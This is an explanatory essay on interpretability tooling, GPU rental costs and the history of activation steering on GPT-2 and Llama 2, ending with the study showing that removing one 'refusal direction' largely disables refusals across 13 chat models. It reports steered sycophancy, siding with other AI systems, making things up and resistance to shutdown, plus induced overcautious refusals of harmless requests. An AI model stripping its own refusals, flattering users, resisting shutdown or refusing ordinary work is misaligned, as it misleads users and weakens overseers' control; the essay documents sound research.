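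The first release mostly covered base models. For chat models, it included only a few layers of the nine-billion version, which limited its use for studying refusal and sycophancy. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), released in December 2025, covered every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, and included a version of each autoencoder for the matching chat model. By May 2026, other researchers had built on this release in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which examines how further training changes a model.

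Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page shows how to load an autoencoder in a few lines of code with SAELens, a library that also offers published autoencoders for other models, including GPT-2 small. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) demo lets people explore features of the largest Gemma 3 chat model in a web browser, so a fellow can check in an afternoon whether an idea is worth writing code for.

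Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders. A transcoder uses a small number of features to imitate the calculation that part of a layer performs, whereas an autoencoder describes the activations at one point. With transcoders, researchers can trace a circuit, which is a chain of features in which those in one layer affect those in later layers, up to the model's answer. Software for finding, drawing and testing circuits used to be spread over several libraries. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) combined it in one, *circuit-tracer*, so researchers don't have to make separate programs work together.

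ARENA, a programming course in AI safety, saves training time because people who have done its interpretability exercises can start a fellowship with working code for the standard methods. Callum McDougall wrote the interpretability tutorials using TransformerLens and later added one on nnsight. They include exercises, solutions and code to copy. Students build GPT-2 from scratch and then repeat the published research behind the experiment with John and Mary. More recently, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provided notebooks that reproduce key findings from across the field.

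Everyone can download these materials on the same day, so they give fellows little head start over other researchers. They can also keep people working on older models, because an autoencoder trained on one model generally can't be used on another. Google released Gemma 4 four months after Gemma Scope 2 came out for Gemma 3. A fellow who wanted to study the newer model had to train new autoencoders or work without them.

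### Where the tools fail or mislead

Some errors in this kind of code produce no warning. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, the layers of Qwen and Llama models began to return a plain array of numbers instead of a bundle with that array as its first item. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Suppose a program processes 20 texts at once and adds a steering vector to the first item of a layer's output. After the update, that item contains only the first text's numbers, so the program could steer that text and not the other 19. The researcher might then conclude that the vector has a weak effect.

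nnterp guards against this by running tests when it loads a model, for example to check that changing an activation changes the output, and it caught the problem on the first day. But Dumas describes these tests as sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs can get past them.

If a TransformerLens run crashes halfway, a hook can stay attached and affect every later run. Versions 1 and 2 adjusted a model's weights on loading to make some analyses easier, but version 3 does so only on request. Activations saved with an older version may therefore not match those from version 3, even for the same model and text.

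Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to small numerical differences. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page explains that a tiny rounding error can send a token to a different expert, which produces a noticeably different result. In tests on one such model, Mixtral, the errors in the raw scores were small on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.002, but they could still matter in an experiment that looks for small effects.

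No library can check that an experiment matches its description. For example, the text of the TransformerLens demo describes switching off attention head 7 in the first layer, but the code switches off head 8. The program still runs normally and gives a believable number.

The choice of library also affects how much a fellow can get done. In one test, *vLLM-Lens* recorded the activations at one layer while a model with 30 billion weights wrote 1,000 answers. It was about 45 times as fast as TransformerLens and 11 times as fast as the version of nnsight that its developers tested. They ran the comparison on the computers for which they had tuned their own software, and they say that a newer version of nnsight is about as fast on a single graphics card. vLLM-Lens also handles only the residual stream, so researchers who need to look inside a layer are better off with the slower tools. This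 limit may matter less over time, because the developers found that AI coding agents could add new hooks fairly easily.

Sparse autoencoders are harder to trust than the libraries because researchers have no agreed way to judge their quality, as Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged when they released theirs. Barez and colleagues list several known faults: some features never activate, some duplicate each other, and some fail to activate where they should because a more specific feature has absorbed them. Features can also change when researchers repeat the training from a different random starting point, and those that do may reflect the training run more than the model. Gemma Scope 2 includes repeated runs for some of its autoencoders, so researchers can at least check whether a feature recurs.

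The automatic scores that people use to judge features are also unreliable. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores fail to separate trained models from models with random weights, which have learned nothing. A fellow who finds high-scoring features in a downloaded autoencoder therefore still has to show that they matter, for instance by changing them and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

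Free materials can also influence which questions people choose. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the Google DeepMind team behind the release has given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still considered them useful enough to release a larger set. A newcomer who tries to improve sparse autoencoders mainly because so many are available would be entering an area that one of its leading teams has partly left.

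## What the experiments cost in rented computing

Most people who experiment on an open-weight model rent a graphics card by the hour. The two cards that matter most here are Nvidia's A100, from 2020, and the faster H100, from 2022. The H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the A100 has 40 or 80.

### Memory sets the first limit

A slow card only makes an experiment take longer, but a card with too little memory can't run it at all. The weights take up most of the space:

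memory for the weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

The table shows the minimum memory required at the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, at 4 bits, and for ordinary training, along with the number of 80-gigabyte cards needed to provide it.

| Weights in the model | Running at 16 bits | Running at 4 bits | Training every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB (1 card) | 3.5 GB (1 card) | 112 GB (2 cards) |
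| 70 billion | 140 GB (2 cards) | 35 GB (1 card) | 1,120 GB (14 cards) |
| 405 billion | 810 GB (11 cards) | 203 GB (3 cards) | 6,480 GB (81 cards) |

Storing a model at 4 bits means rounding each weight to one of 16 values, with a few extra numbers to set the scale. A model with 70 billion weights then fits on one GPU. The rounding slightly changes the activations, so it may account for part of a small effect found in an interpretability experiment. A fellow can explore at 4 bits and rent a second GPU for the final run at 16 bits.

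A model also needs memory while it writes, because it stores vectors called keys and values for every token so far to avoid recalculating them. In the smallest Llama 2, these take up about half a megabyte per token, so writing 50 answers at once, each 500 tokens long including the question, adds 13 GB. The 70-billion-parameter version shares these vectors between parts of each layer and needs about 8 GB for the same job.

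Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient (which shows how to change it), four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages that the usual training method keeps. Activations take additional memory.

### The cost of one steering vector

Suppose a fellow wants a steering vector for sycophancy in Llama 2, first in the 7-billion version and then in the 70-billion one. The assumptions are:

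- The fellow computes the vector from 1,000 pairs of texts, with 250 tokens in each text, or 500,000 tokens in all.
- The test covers 15 layers, five steering strengths and 100 questions. That makes 7,500 answers of 200 tokens, or 1.5 million tokens.
- Both models run at 16 bits on 80-gigabyte A100s, one card for the small model and two for the large one. The two cards take turns, because each holds half the layers.
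- An A100 costs $1.94 an hour. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives this as the median advertised price for November 2026. It covers both sizes of A100, so the 80-gigabyte card may cost a little more.

Reading a text takes about two arithmetic operations per weight per token:

time = 2 × weights × tokens / operations per second

An A100 can do at most 312 trillion such operations a second. At 30% of that rate, the small model processes all 2,000 texts in 75 seconds and the large one in about 12 minutes.

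Generating text is slower because the card has to read every weight from memory for each new token. An A100 reads about two terabytes a second, so each token in an answer takes at least 7 milliseconds with the small model and 70 with the large one. Generating 50 answers at a time limits the total speed to about 7,000 and 700 tokens a second. Ordinary research code runs well below these limits, so the example assumes 1,000 and 250.

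| | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the vector | 1 minute | 12 minutes |
| Testing it | 25 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Card-hours for one clean run | 0.44 | 3.75 |
| Cost of one clean run | $0.85 | $7 |
| Cost of keeping the cards for 40 hours | $78 | $155 |

The last row gives the realistic cost, because the rental company also charges for the card while the fellow is debugging, and experiments rarely work the first time. Even so, a working week on the large model costs about a tenth of the weekly stipend that MATS now pays.

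Scoring the answers can cost more than producing them. If a closed model grades all 7,500 answers and reads 500 tokens per answer, it processes 3.75 million tokens. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that it was paying about $5 per million tokens on average for its own use of AI. At that rate, the grading costs about $19, over 20 times as much as a clean run of the small model, though a cheaper grader would reduce the difference.

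### Fine-tuning and sparse autoencoders

Fine-tuning every weight of the 70-billion model would take at least 14 cards. Most fellows can avoid this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021. It leaves the original weights alone and trains two small matrices beside each chosen large one:

W′ = W + BA

In the smallest Llama 2, a typical W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they have only 65,536 numbers. Adding such pairs to two matrices in each of the 32 layers gives 4.2 million trainable numbers, about 0.06% of the model. Only these need gradients and running averages, so the memory for them drops to about 67 megabytes. The frozen weights still take up 14 gigabytes.

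A fellow might train a model on 5,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, making three passes through the data. LoRA needs about four operations per weight per token, so on the assumptions above, training the small model takes 37 minutes and costs about $1.20. The large model fits on one card with its frozen weights stored at 4 bits. Training it takes a little over six hours and costs about $12, plus the cost of the time the card spends unpacking the weights.

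LoRA can make only the changes that fit into those small matrices. This limit matters most for negative results, because full fine-tuning might have taught a behaviour that the model failed to learn with LoRA.

A single sparse autoencoder is also affordable. Training one on a middle layer of the 7-billion-parameter model would cost $29, assuming 500 million tokens of text and 65,536 features. Running the first half of the model over the text takes about 10 hours on an A100, and training the autoencoder takes about 5 more. Training on the activations as the model produces them avoids having to save them, which would take about four terabytes of disk space.

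Training an autoencoder on ten times as much text costs ten times as much, and studying a whole model takes hundreds of autoencoders. Gemma Scope used roughly a fifth as much computing as training GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. On rented A100s, Gemma Scope's share would take around 186,000 card-hours and cost $360,000. Google used its own chips, so this is not what the company paid.

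### What a card has cost since 2023

The most complete public record of H100 rental prices is SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite column below is a market average weighted toward the largest cloud companies. The ranges cover the middle half of prices. All figures are in dollars per card per hour.

| Period | Composite | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
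| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |

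In 2023, Amazon's list price for a machine with eight 40-gigabyte A100 cards was $32.77 an hour, or about $4.10 a card. Smaller companies charged less. The November 2026 median of $1.94 covers many providers, so comparing it with Amazon's price overstates how far the price of any one service fell.

H100 rental prices fell until late 2025, then rose. The price on one-year contracts increased by almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase mainly to demand from AI agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models. Higher memory chip prices also made new servers more expensive, and some operators delayed or abandoned plans to install them. The popularity of open-weight models, which gave fellows more to study, therefore also helped raise the cost of their experiments.

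By autumn, measures of the hourly price of renting an H100 varied widely. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that figure for completed rentals from specialist cloud companies on 16 October, while a sample of advertised prices had a median of $3.53. Sarı puts the advertised median for November at $3.92, but one provider charged $1.79. A fellow who shops around can therefore pay less than half the typical advertised rate. Spot rentals, which the provider can interrupt at any time, are cheaper still, with a discount of about 46% for cards of the H100 and A100 generations. A steering experiment that saves its results as it goes loses little work when interrupted.

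Prices rose over most of 2026 but may now be falling. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports, using figures from the data firm Silicon Data, that the spot rental price of the B200, a newer Nvidia card, was 28% higher in November than in May. That was a much larger rise than for the H100 or A100. But in late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in the preceding weeks. Both reports can be true, because a comparison of May with November would hide a decline that had only just begun.

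Text from closed models has meanwhile become cheaper. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Price changes in 2026 have therefore helped fellows who only send prompts to closed models or use one as a grader, but have mostly hurt those who rent GPUs.

### What gave fellows access

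The first steering experiment on Llama 2 was cheap because Meta had already paid to train the model and steering needs so little computation, not because rental prices had fallen. Rimsky published the results in August 2023, when the price of renting an H100 was near its peak. Forty hours on one H100 cost $265 at the composite price for that half-year, and the same time on an A100 cost $164 at Amazon's price. Running the 70-billion-parameter model on four A100s would have cost $656. A programme, a mentor or many fellows could have paid these sums without a fall in prices.

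Fellowships now provide far more computing than such an experiment needs. The $16,000 a month that MATS offers from January 2027 would pay for about 8,200 hours on an A100, enough to keep eleven of them running day and night. Anthropic mentioned about $15,000 a month for computing in its call for 2026 fellows.

A budget of this size mainly changes how a fellow works. With an allocation, a fellow can repeat an experiment on several model families and sizes and run the controls that a reviewer will ask for, rather than testing one model and switching the rented GPU off at night to save their own money. The refusal study, which covered 13 models, relied on donated computing. For such projects, free allocation probably mattered more than the hourly price.

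Allocation also protects fellows from shortages. SemiAnalysis explains that providers usually set a fixed on-demand price and change it only occasionally, so when demand rises, the cards run out before the price changes. From February to April 2026, on-demand H100s were sold out. SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64 H100s or H200s (a version with more memory) to rent together, and half the providers it asked had none left. Few fellows need 64 cards, but some large providers had also stopped renting out single machines. A programme that already held a contract could keep its fellows working through those months, while an independent researcher with the same money might have found no cards to rent.

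This matters most for the largest open models. At 16 bits, a model with a trillion weights needs 25 cards for the weights alone, which in practice means four machines with eight cards each. At the November median price for the H100, those machines cost $125 an hour, or about $5,000 for a 40-hour week. MATS's current budget would cover three such weeks a month. Storing the weights at 4 bits cuts them to 500 GB, which fits on one machine. NDIF, the shared service, is a free alternative for the models it hosts.

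A smaller group of questions depended on access to a mentor's own cluster. Some concerned closed models, whose weights can't be rented at any price. Others needed computing on the scale of Gemma Scope, whose computing cost of $360,000 is more than seven times what MATS now offers one fellow over three months.

Experiments on what causes a behaviour during training have also stayed too expensive. The cleanest way to find out whether a certain kind of text makes a model sycophantic is to train the model twice from scratch, once with that text and once without. Meta reported using 184,320 A100-hours to train the smallest Llama 2, which at November's price is about $358,000 per run. Fellows studying such questions had to train much smaller models or use the saved checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo.

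## Steering and refusal: the work that followed Llama 2

Steering was among the cheapest experiments a fellow could run, and MATS researchers were doing it before Llama 2 came out. The work that led to the 2024 refusal study began on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in November 2019.

### Activation addition on GPT-2

A team led by Alex Turner published its first results as a blog post in May 2023 and as a paper, *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), that August. Three of the paper's six authors gave MATS as their affiliation.

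The team wanted to change what a model writes without retraining it. Activation addition does this in four steps:

1. Write two short prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Run the model on each and save the residual stream just before one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first and multiply the result by a number that sets the strength.
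4. Add the result to the residual stream at the same layer while the model processes some other text.

Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector changed the continuation to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

To measure the effect, Turner and colleagues added a vector for weddings at each of the model's 48 layers in turn, and had the model continue "I went up to my friend and said" 200 times per layer. At layer 6, more than 90% of the continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector. The model's answers to general knowledge questions hardly changed.

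The method was quick to use but unreliable. Turner's team found most of its working prompt pairs in minutes, and several of the striking ones in the first hour. But adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" did not work, and adding a wedding vector too strongly produced broken sentences. Each example in the paper is also the best of three attempts, so the examples make the method look somewhat better than it was.

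This first step fits the timing explanation badly. The weights of GPT-2-XL had been public for three and a half years. The team used TransformerLens, which dates from 2022, but a good programmer could have written the same experiment with PyTorch hooks in 2020. The experiment ran on a single workstation card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Other researchers had already steered language models with vectors found through a slower search. As far as one can tell, the missing piece was the idea that simple subtraction would be enough. Turner and two colleagues had already tried it on a small network that solves mazes.

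GPT-2 limited what the team could show. The smaller versions were so weak that it was hard to tell whether the method or the model was failing, and even GPT-2-XL reasoned too poorly to test how steering affected reasoning. One team member also experimented with Vicuna, a chat model that university researchers had built on Llama 1, but the team left those results out of its post. By May 2023, the team therefore had a method that required little compute but needed a better model, and at least one candidate other than Llama 2 was available.

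### From opinions to facts in Llama 2

Nina Rimsky, who now publishes as Nina Panickssery, applied activation steering to Llama 2 in the summer of 2023, starting with *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*.

Rimsky replaced the single pair of prompts with 5,000 pairs, sampled from a sycophancy dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. In each pair, an invented person describes themselves, gives an opinion and asks whether the model agrees. One version ends with the answer that flatters the person and the other with the opposite. Rimsky ran the seven-billion-parameter base model on both versions, saved the residual stream at the last token after a late layer, and averaged the differences between the two versions. This took about 30 minutes on one A100, or roughly $2 at Amazon's 2023 price.

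She then tested the vector on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The opinions in the dataset had no correct answers, but the vector still changed how truthfully the model answered factual questions. Asked where fortune cookies came from, the model answered "China" when she added the vector and replied that no one knew for sure when she subtracted it. Rimsky concluded that flattering someone's opinions and repeating popular falsehoods have a partly shared cause inside the model.

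The evidence was preliminary. Oddly, the sycophancy vector had a weaker effect on questions written specifically to provoke sycophancy. Some answers given with the vector added were also incoherent. In one, the model said that humans had landed on the moon and then called the landing a hoax.

Rimsky ended the post with a list of next steps, starting with chat models and larger models, and worked through much of it over the next five months. A post on 9 August covered the seven-billion-parameter chat model. Adding the vector made the model more agreeable, and adding it at some layers even made the model accept that 2 + 2 = 5. Subtracting the vector had much less effect. A post on 16 August discussed the datasets, and another on 26 August covered using steering to test a model's safety training, including its refusals.

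Readers of the 9 August post raised an objection that Rimsky later tested. One argued that Meta had probably not trained Llama 2 against obvious sycophancy, and that the behaviour would have gone away if it had. Ordinary fine-tuning might therefore work as well as steering, so showing that steering worked was not enough.

### How contrastive activation addition works

In December 2023, Rimsky and colleagues published a general version of the method, contrastive activation addition. Each pair of examples is now the same multiple-choice question followed by a different answer letter, (A) or (B). One letter stands for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. The researcher saves the activations at the answer letter in both versions and averages the differences over all n pairs:

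v = (1/n) × sum of (activation with the behaviour − activation without it)

While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the residual stream h at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers instead of 4,096, and that later layers used the first to decide how far to agree with the user and the second to keep track of the topic. Three pairs of examples might look like this:

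| Pair | With sycophancy | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 4) | (1, 5) | (1, −1) |
| 3 | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) |

The average difference is v = (2, 0). If h = (1, 3) when the model is processing a new question, then α = 1 gives (3, 3), which means more agreement on the same topic, and α = −1 gives (−1, 3), which means less agreement.

A single pair would have worked less well. The first pair alone gives v = (2, 1), and adding that to h gives (3, 4), which changes the topic as well as the agreement. Averaging the pairs cancels the accidental differences in the second number. It also cancels the difference between the letters if the sycophantic answer is (A) about as often as (B). Activation addition used one pair, and Rimsky and colleagues give this as a reason it did not work consistently.

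The two methods also differ in where they add the vector. Turner's team added it starting at the first token of the prompt, while Rimsky's team added it to every token after the user's question, so it keeps affecting the model throughout its response.

### What steering did to Llama 2

Rimsky and colleagues tested seven behaviours in the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights. They used between 290 and 1,000 pairs to make each vector and kept 50 other questions for testing. Steering worked best at layer 13 of the smaller model and at layer 14 or 15 of the larger one.

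The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion model assigned to the answer showing each behaviour, with α = −1, 0 and 1.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AI systems | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Making things up | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
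| Accepting being switched off | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The paper labels the fifth behaviour "survival instinct", but its scoring instructions and sample answers show that a higher score means the model is more willing to be switched off.

For six of the seven behaviours, adding the vector raised the score and subtracting it lowered the score. The exception was sycophancy, the behaviour that had prompted the project, where adding the vector lowered the score by 0.03. A drop that small means little with only 50 questions, but the score clearly did not increase.

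Steering also added to the effect of written instructions. Telling the model to accept correction raised that score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the steering vector raised it to 0.93.

Multiple-choice questions are artificial, so the team also had GPT-4 score free-text answers from 0 to 10. In the seven-billion-parameter model, sycophancy now moved as expected, from 0.58 without steering to 1.26 with the vector added and 0.26 with it subtracted, though these are small changes at the bottom of the scale. Refusal scores barely changed, at 4.60, 4.62 and 4.62. The refusal vector influenced the choice between two written answers but evidently had little effect on whether the model refused in its own words. The later refusal study had to address this difference.

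Steering somewhat reduced the model's general ability. Larger multiples of the vectors made the writing worse, so the team kept α small. On a two-option version of the MMLU knowledge test, the 13-billion model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Guessing would score 0.50, so the largest drop, which came from subtracting the vector for making things up, removed almost half the model's lead over guessing. Rimsky and colleagues nonetheless describe the effect of steering on the test as not significant.

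### The comparison with fine-tuning

To answer the objection about ordinary training, the team fine-tuned the seven-billion chat model on the same multiple-choice questions. It made two versions for each behaviour, one trained on the answers that showed the behaviour and one on the opposite answers. GPT-4 then scored free-text answers from the steered model and from the fine-tuned versions, with and without steering. These are the scores when the aim was to increase the behaviour:

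| Behaviour | Unchanged | Steering | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AI systems | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Accepting correction | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Making things up | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Accepting being switched off | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
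| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

Fine-tuning alone had a larger effect than steering alone on five of the seven behaviours. When the aim was to reduce a behaviour, fine-tuning did better on four and steering on three. Steering had better results when added to fine-tuning, where it pushed the model further in both directions on three behaviours.

Rimsky and colleagues single out sycophancy, where the fine-tuned model scored zero, as a case in which training on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to free text. But in their own results, the model chose the sycophantic answer on only 44% of held-out multiple-choice questions after being trained to choose it, which is worse than guessing. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the model never learned the behaviour. The team acknowledges that it did not tune the training settings and that better ones could have narrowed steering's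 advantage.

Steering was cheaper than fine-tuning, though both cost very little. Making one steering vector took under five minutes on one rented graphics card, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two. The difference matters to someone who wants to try dozens of behaviours in an afternoon, but a fellow could have afforded either for a single experiment.

Rimsky and colleagues published the paper at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing.

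### Six attention heads and a pie

By autumn 2023 Rimsky was mentoring a project of her own through SPAR, with Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso. On 8 December, Arditi and Obeso published *Refusal mechanisms* (2023), a report of early experiments on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

They wanted to find which parts of the model make it refuse. They wrote 16 requests for instructions to make something dangerous and 16 for something harmless, all with the same wording except for the object. To measure refusal, they subtracted the model's raw score for beginning its answer with "Sure" from its score for "Sorry". They then used activation patching to look for activations from dangerous requests that would make the model refuse harmless ones.

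Arditi and Obeso found that patching six of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens, was enough to change how it answered a harmless request. When asked for a pie recipe, the patched model responded with a warning about illegal ingredients. When they doubled the six heads' contribution, it refused outright, saying that pies might promote unhealthy eating.

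The model still identified the request as being about a pie. Arditi and Obeso inferred that it represents the task separately from whether the task is harmful, and that the heads carry only the information about harm. They also averaged the difference in the heads' outputs between harmful and harmless requests, which gave them a first "refusal direction" for this one model.

The six heads could cause refusal, but the model did not need them to refuse. When the pair replaced the heads' outputs with those from a harmless request, the model still refused dangerous requests as firmly as before, so other parts of it must also have been able to trigger refusal. The pair planned to look for the full circuit.

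### One direction in 13 models

Arditi continued the project in the Winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS, where Nanda and Wes Gurnee supervised it. Obeso stayed on the team, and Aaquib Syed, another MATS fellow, joined. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published the result as a post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, on 27 April 2024 and as a paper in June.

The team began with the circuit, as planned. Using activation patching and two related methods, they found its rough outline but learned little about refusal. They then asked instead whether the residual stream contained a single feature that led to refusal, regardless of which components had written it.

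A direction is a vector with its length ignored. If r is a vector of length one pointing in that direction, the strength of the direction in the residual stream h is their dot product:

strength = h · r

In the two-number example above, r is (1, 0), so an activation of (3, 3) has a strength of 3 and one of (−1, 3) has a strength of −1. If one direction controls refusal, its strength should be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Changing the strength should also change whether the model refuses. This second test matters more, because the strength could differ between harmful and harmless requests without causing refusal.

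In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of the 13 chat models they tested. The models had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights and came from five families: Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma and 01.AI's Yi. As in Rimsky's work, the researchers computed each direction from an average difference in activations, here between harmful and harmless instructions. The direction differs from model to model.

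Removing the direction made the models largely stop refusing. When the team raised its strength on harmless requests to the average level for harmful ones, the models began refusing the harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that the subject could be used for harm.

The researchers set out several limits to the finding:

- They do not know how a model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into a written refusal.
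- The direction may stand for something other than refusal, such as harm or danger, or for nothing that people have a word for.
- They extracted it with a simple method that involved some rules of thumb, and a better method might give a cleaner direction. They regard the paper as proof that such a direction exists.
- The result may not hold for larger models, for closed ones, or for future models trained in other ways.
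- Measuring whether a changed model still writes sensibly is difficult, and they consider each of their measures flawed.

Because of the second limit, the paper's title may claim too much. If the direction represents harm rather than refusal, the model recognises harm in one place and refuses as a consequence, so "refusal direction" names the effect instead of the cause. The experiments fit both readings. When a reader asked about base models, the team replied that, according to early checks, these models already contain a feature for harmfulness, which safety training then connects to refusal. This slightly favours the view that the direction represents harm.

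Within a day, Andy Zou objected that the post repeated his group's work without citing it. In 2023 Zou and colleagues had extracted a harmfulness direction from Vicuna and shown that adding it increased refusals of harmless requests by eight percentage points. On 28 April Arditi and colleagues added a section on earlier research to the post and agreed that inducing refusal was not new. They still claimed as their own the evidence that removing one direction blocks refusal, and the demonstration across many models. They presented the paper in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

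### How long each step took

The table counts days from the release of Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 to the first public version of each result.

| Result | Date | Programme | Models | Days after Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition, first post | May 2023 | MATS | GPT-2-XL | Before release |
| *Reducing sycophancy* | By 9 August 2023 | MATS | Llama 2 7B, base | Under 22 |
| Rimsky's second post | 9 August 2023 | MATS | Llama 2 7B, chat | 22 |
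| *Refusal mechanisms* | 8 December 2023 | SPAR | Llama 2 7B, chat | 143 |
| Rimsky and colleagues | December 2023 | MATS | Llama 2 7B and 13B, chat | About 145–165 |
| *Refusal in LLMs* | 27 April 2024 | MATS | Several families | 284 |
| Arditi and colleagues | By 18 June 2024 | MATS | 13 chat models, five families | At most 336 |

Only the two sycophancy posts came soon after Llama 2's release, and only the second of them depended on the model. A much shorter lag is hard to imagine, because Rimsky already had a two-month-old method, a ready-made dataset, a mentor at the company that had published the dataset, and a place in a cohort that was running when the weights appeared.

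The refusal finding took more than nine months. The first experiments on Llama 2 needed no later release, and the averaging method was public by August 2023, so if nothing else was missing, someone could have found the direction that autumn. The team spent months looking for a circuit and changed its approach when that produced little, so the delay came from not knowing which question to ask. The project also had to move from SPAR's autumn round to a MATS winter cohort, and those intake dates probably affected its pace as much as any model release did.

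Later model releases broadened the result, but the experiment did not depend on them. Google released Gemma in February 2024, and Meta released Llama 3 in April, the same month as the post. A team working in August 2023 could have tested Llama 2, Vicuna and the first Qwen model, but this would have made a weaker case that refusal works this way in general.

### What the researchers relied on

TransformerLens contributed less than its popularity would suggest. Arditi and colleagues used it for exploration but ran their main experiments with Hugging Face's Transformers and PyTorch. Arditi said in a comment that the team attached PyTorch hooks directly to the models and wrote only the public demonstration in TransformerLens, to make it easier to follow. One reader who tried to repeat the Llama 3 results noticed that TransformerLens did not seem to support that model yet, so using PyTorch directly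 had a practical benefit. Rimsky's team also used Transformers and PyTorch. Of the three papers, only the one on GPT-2 lists TransformerLens among the software behind its main results.

The library may still have made a difference to the refusal study. During exploration, the team tried out ideas and dropped most of them, and being able to test an idea in minutes may have let Arditi try so many. The paper does not show how much longer this would have taken with hooks alone.

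Florian Tramèr, a professor at ETH Zürich, where Obeso and another author, Daniel Paleka, also worked, donated computing for the refusal study. The first experiments, on Llama 2 7B, could have run without it, but the team later had to repeat every test on all 13 models. Tramèr's donation, like the later model releases, therefore made the result more general.

These projects relied on public data, which accounts of them tend to leave out. Rimsky's first vector came from Anthropic's sycophancy dataset, and the data for most of the seven behaviours in the later paper came from the same collection. There was no dataset for refusal or for making things up, so the team had GPT-4 write one for each. GPT-4 also graded the free-text answers. Without such data, a fellow with Llama 2 would have had to write hundreds of paired questions by hand, which could easily have taken longer than the rest of the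 work for the first post.

In their contribution statement, Arditi and colleagues credit Rimsky with first proposing to extract a linear refusal direction. She had included refusal among the behaviours in her own paper and had then advised the SPAR project. Arditi then discovered that removing a single direction blocks refusal. Because Rimsky had moved from fellow to mentor in a few months, she could pass on her knowledge directly, and a new team that downloaded the same weights would not have had it.

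### Nanda's second thoughts

After the study had passed 400 citations, Nanda wrote about it again in a comment on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. He called it probably one of the most influential papers he had supervised, and his most cited from MATS. He said that many newcomers had told him it got them into mechanistic interpretability, and that it had inspired research at all the leading AI companies.

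The project was meant to explain the circuit behind refusal, and the single direction was a "fallback idea" that Arditi developed from partial results. Nanda did not think the paper was a big deal, because he already considered it "standard wisdom" that models represent most concepts as single directions. He wrote that he was wrong about the paper's importance.

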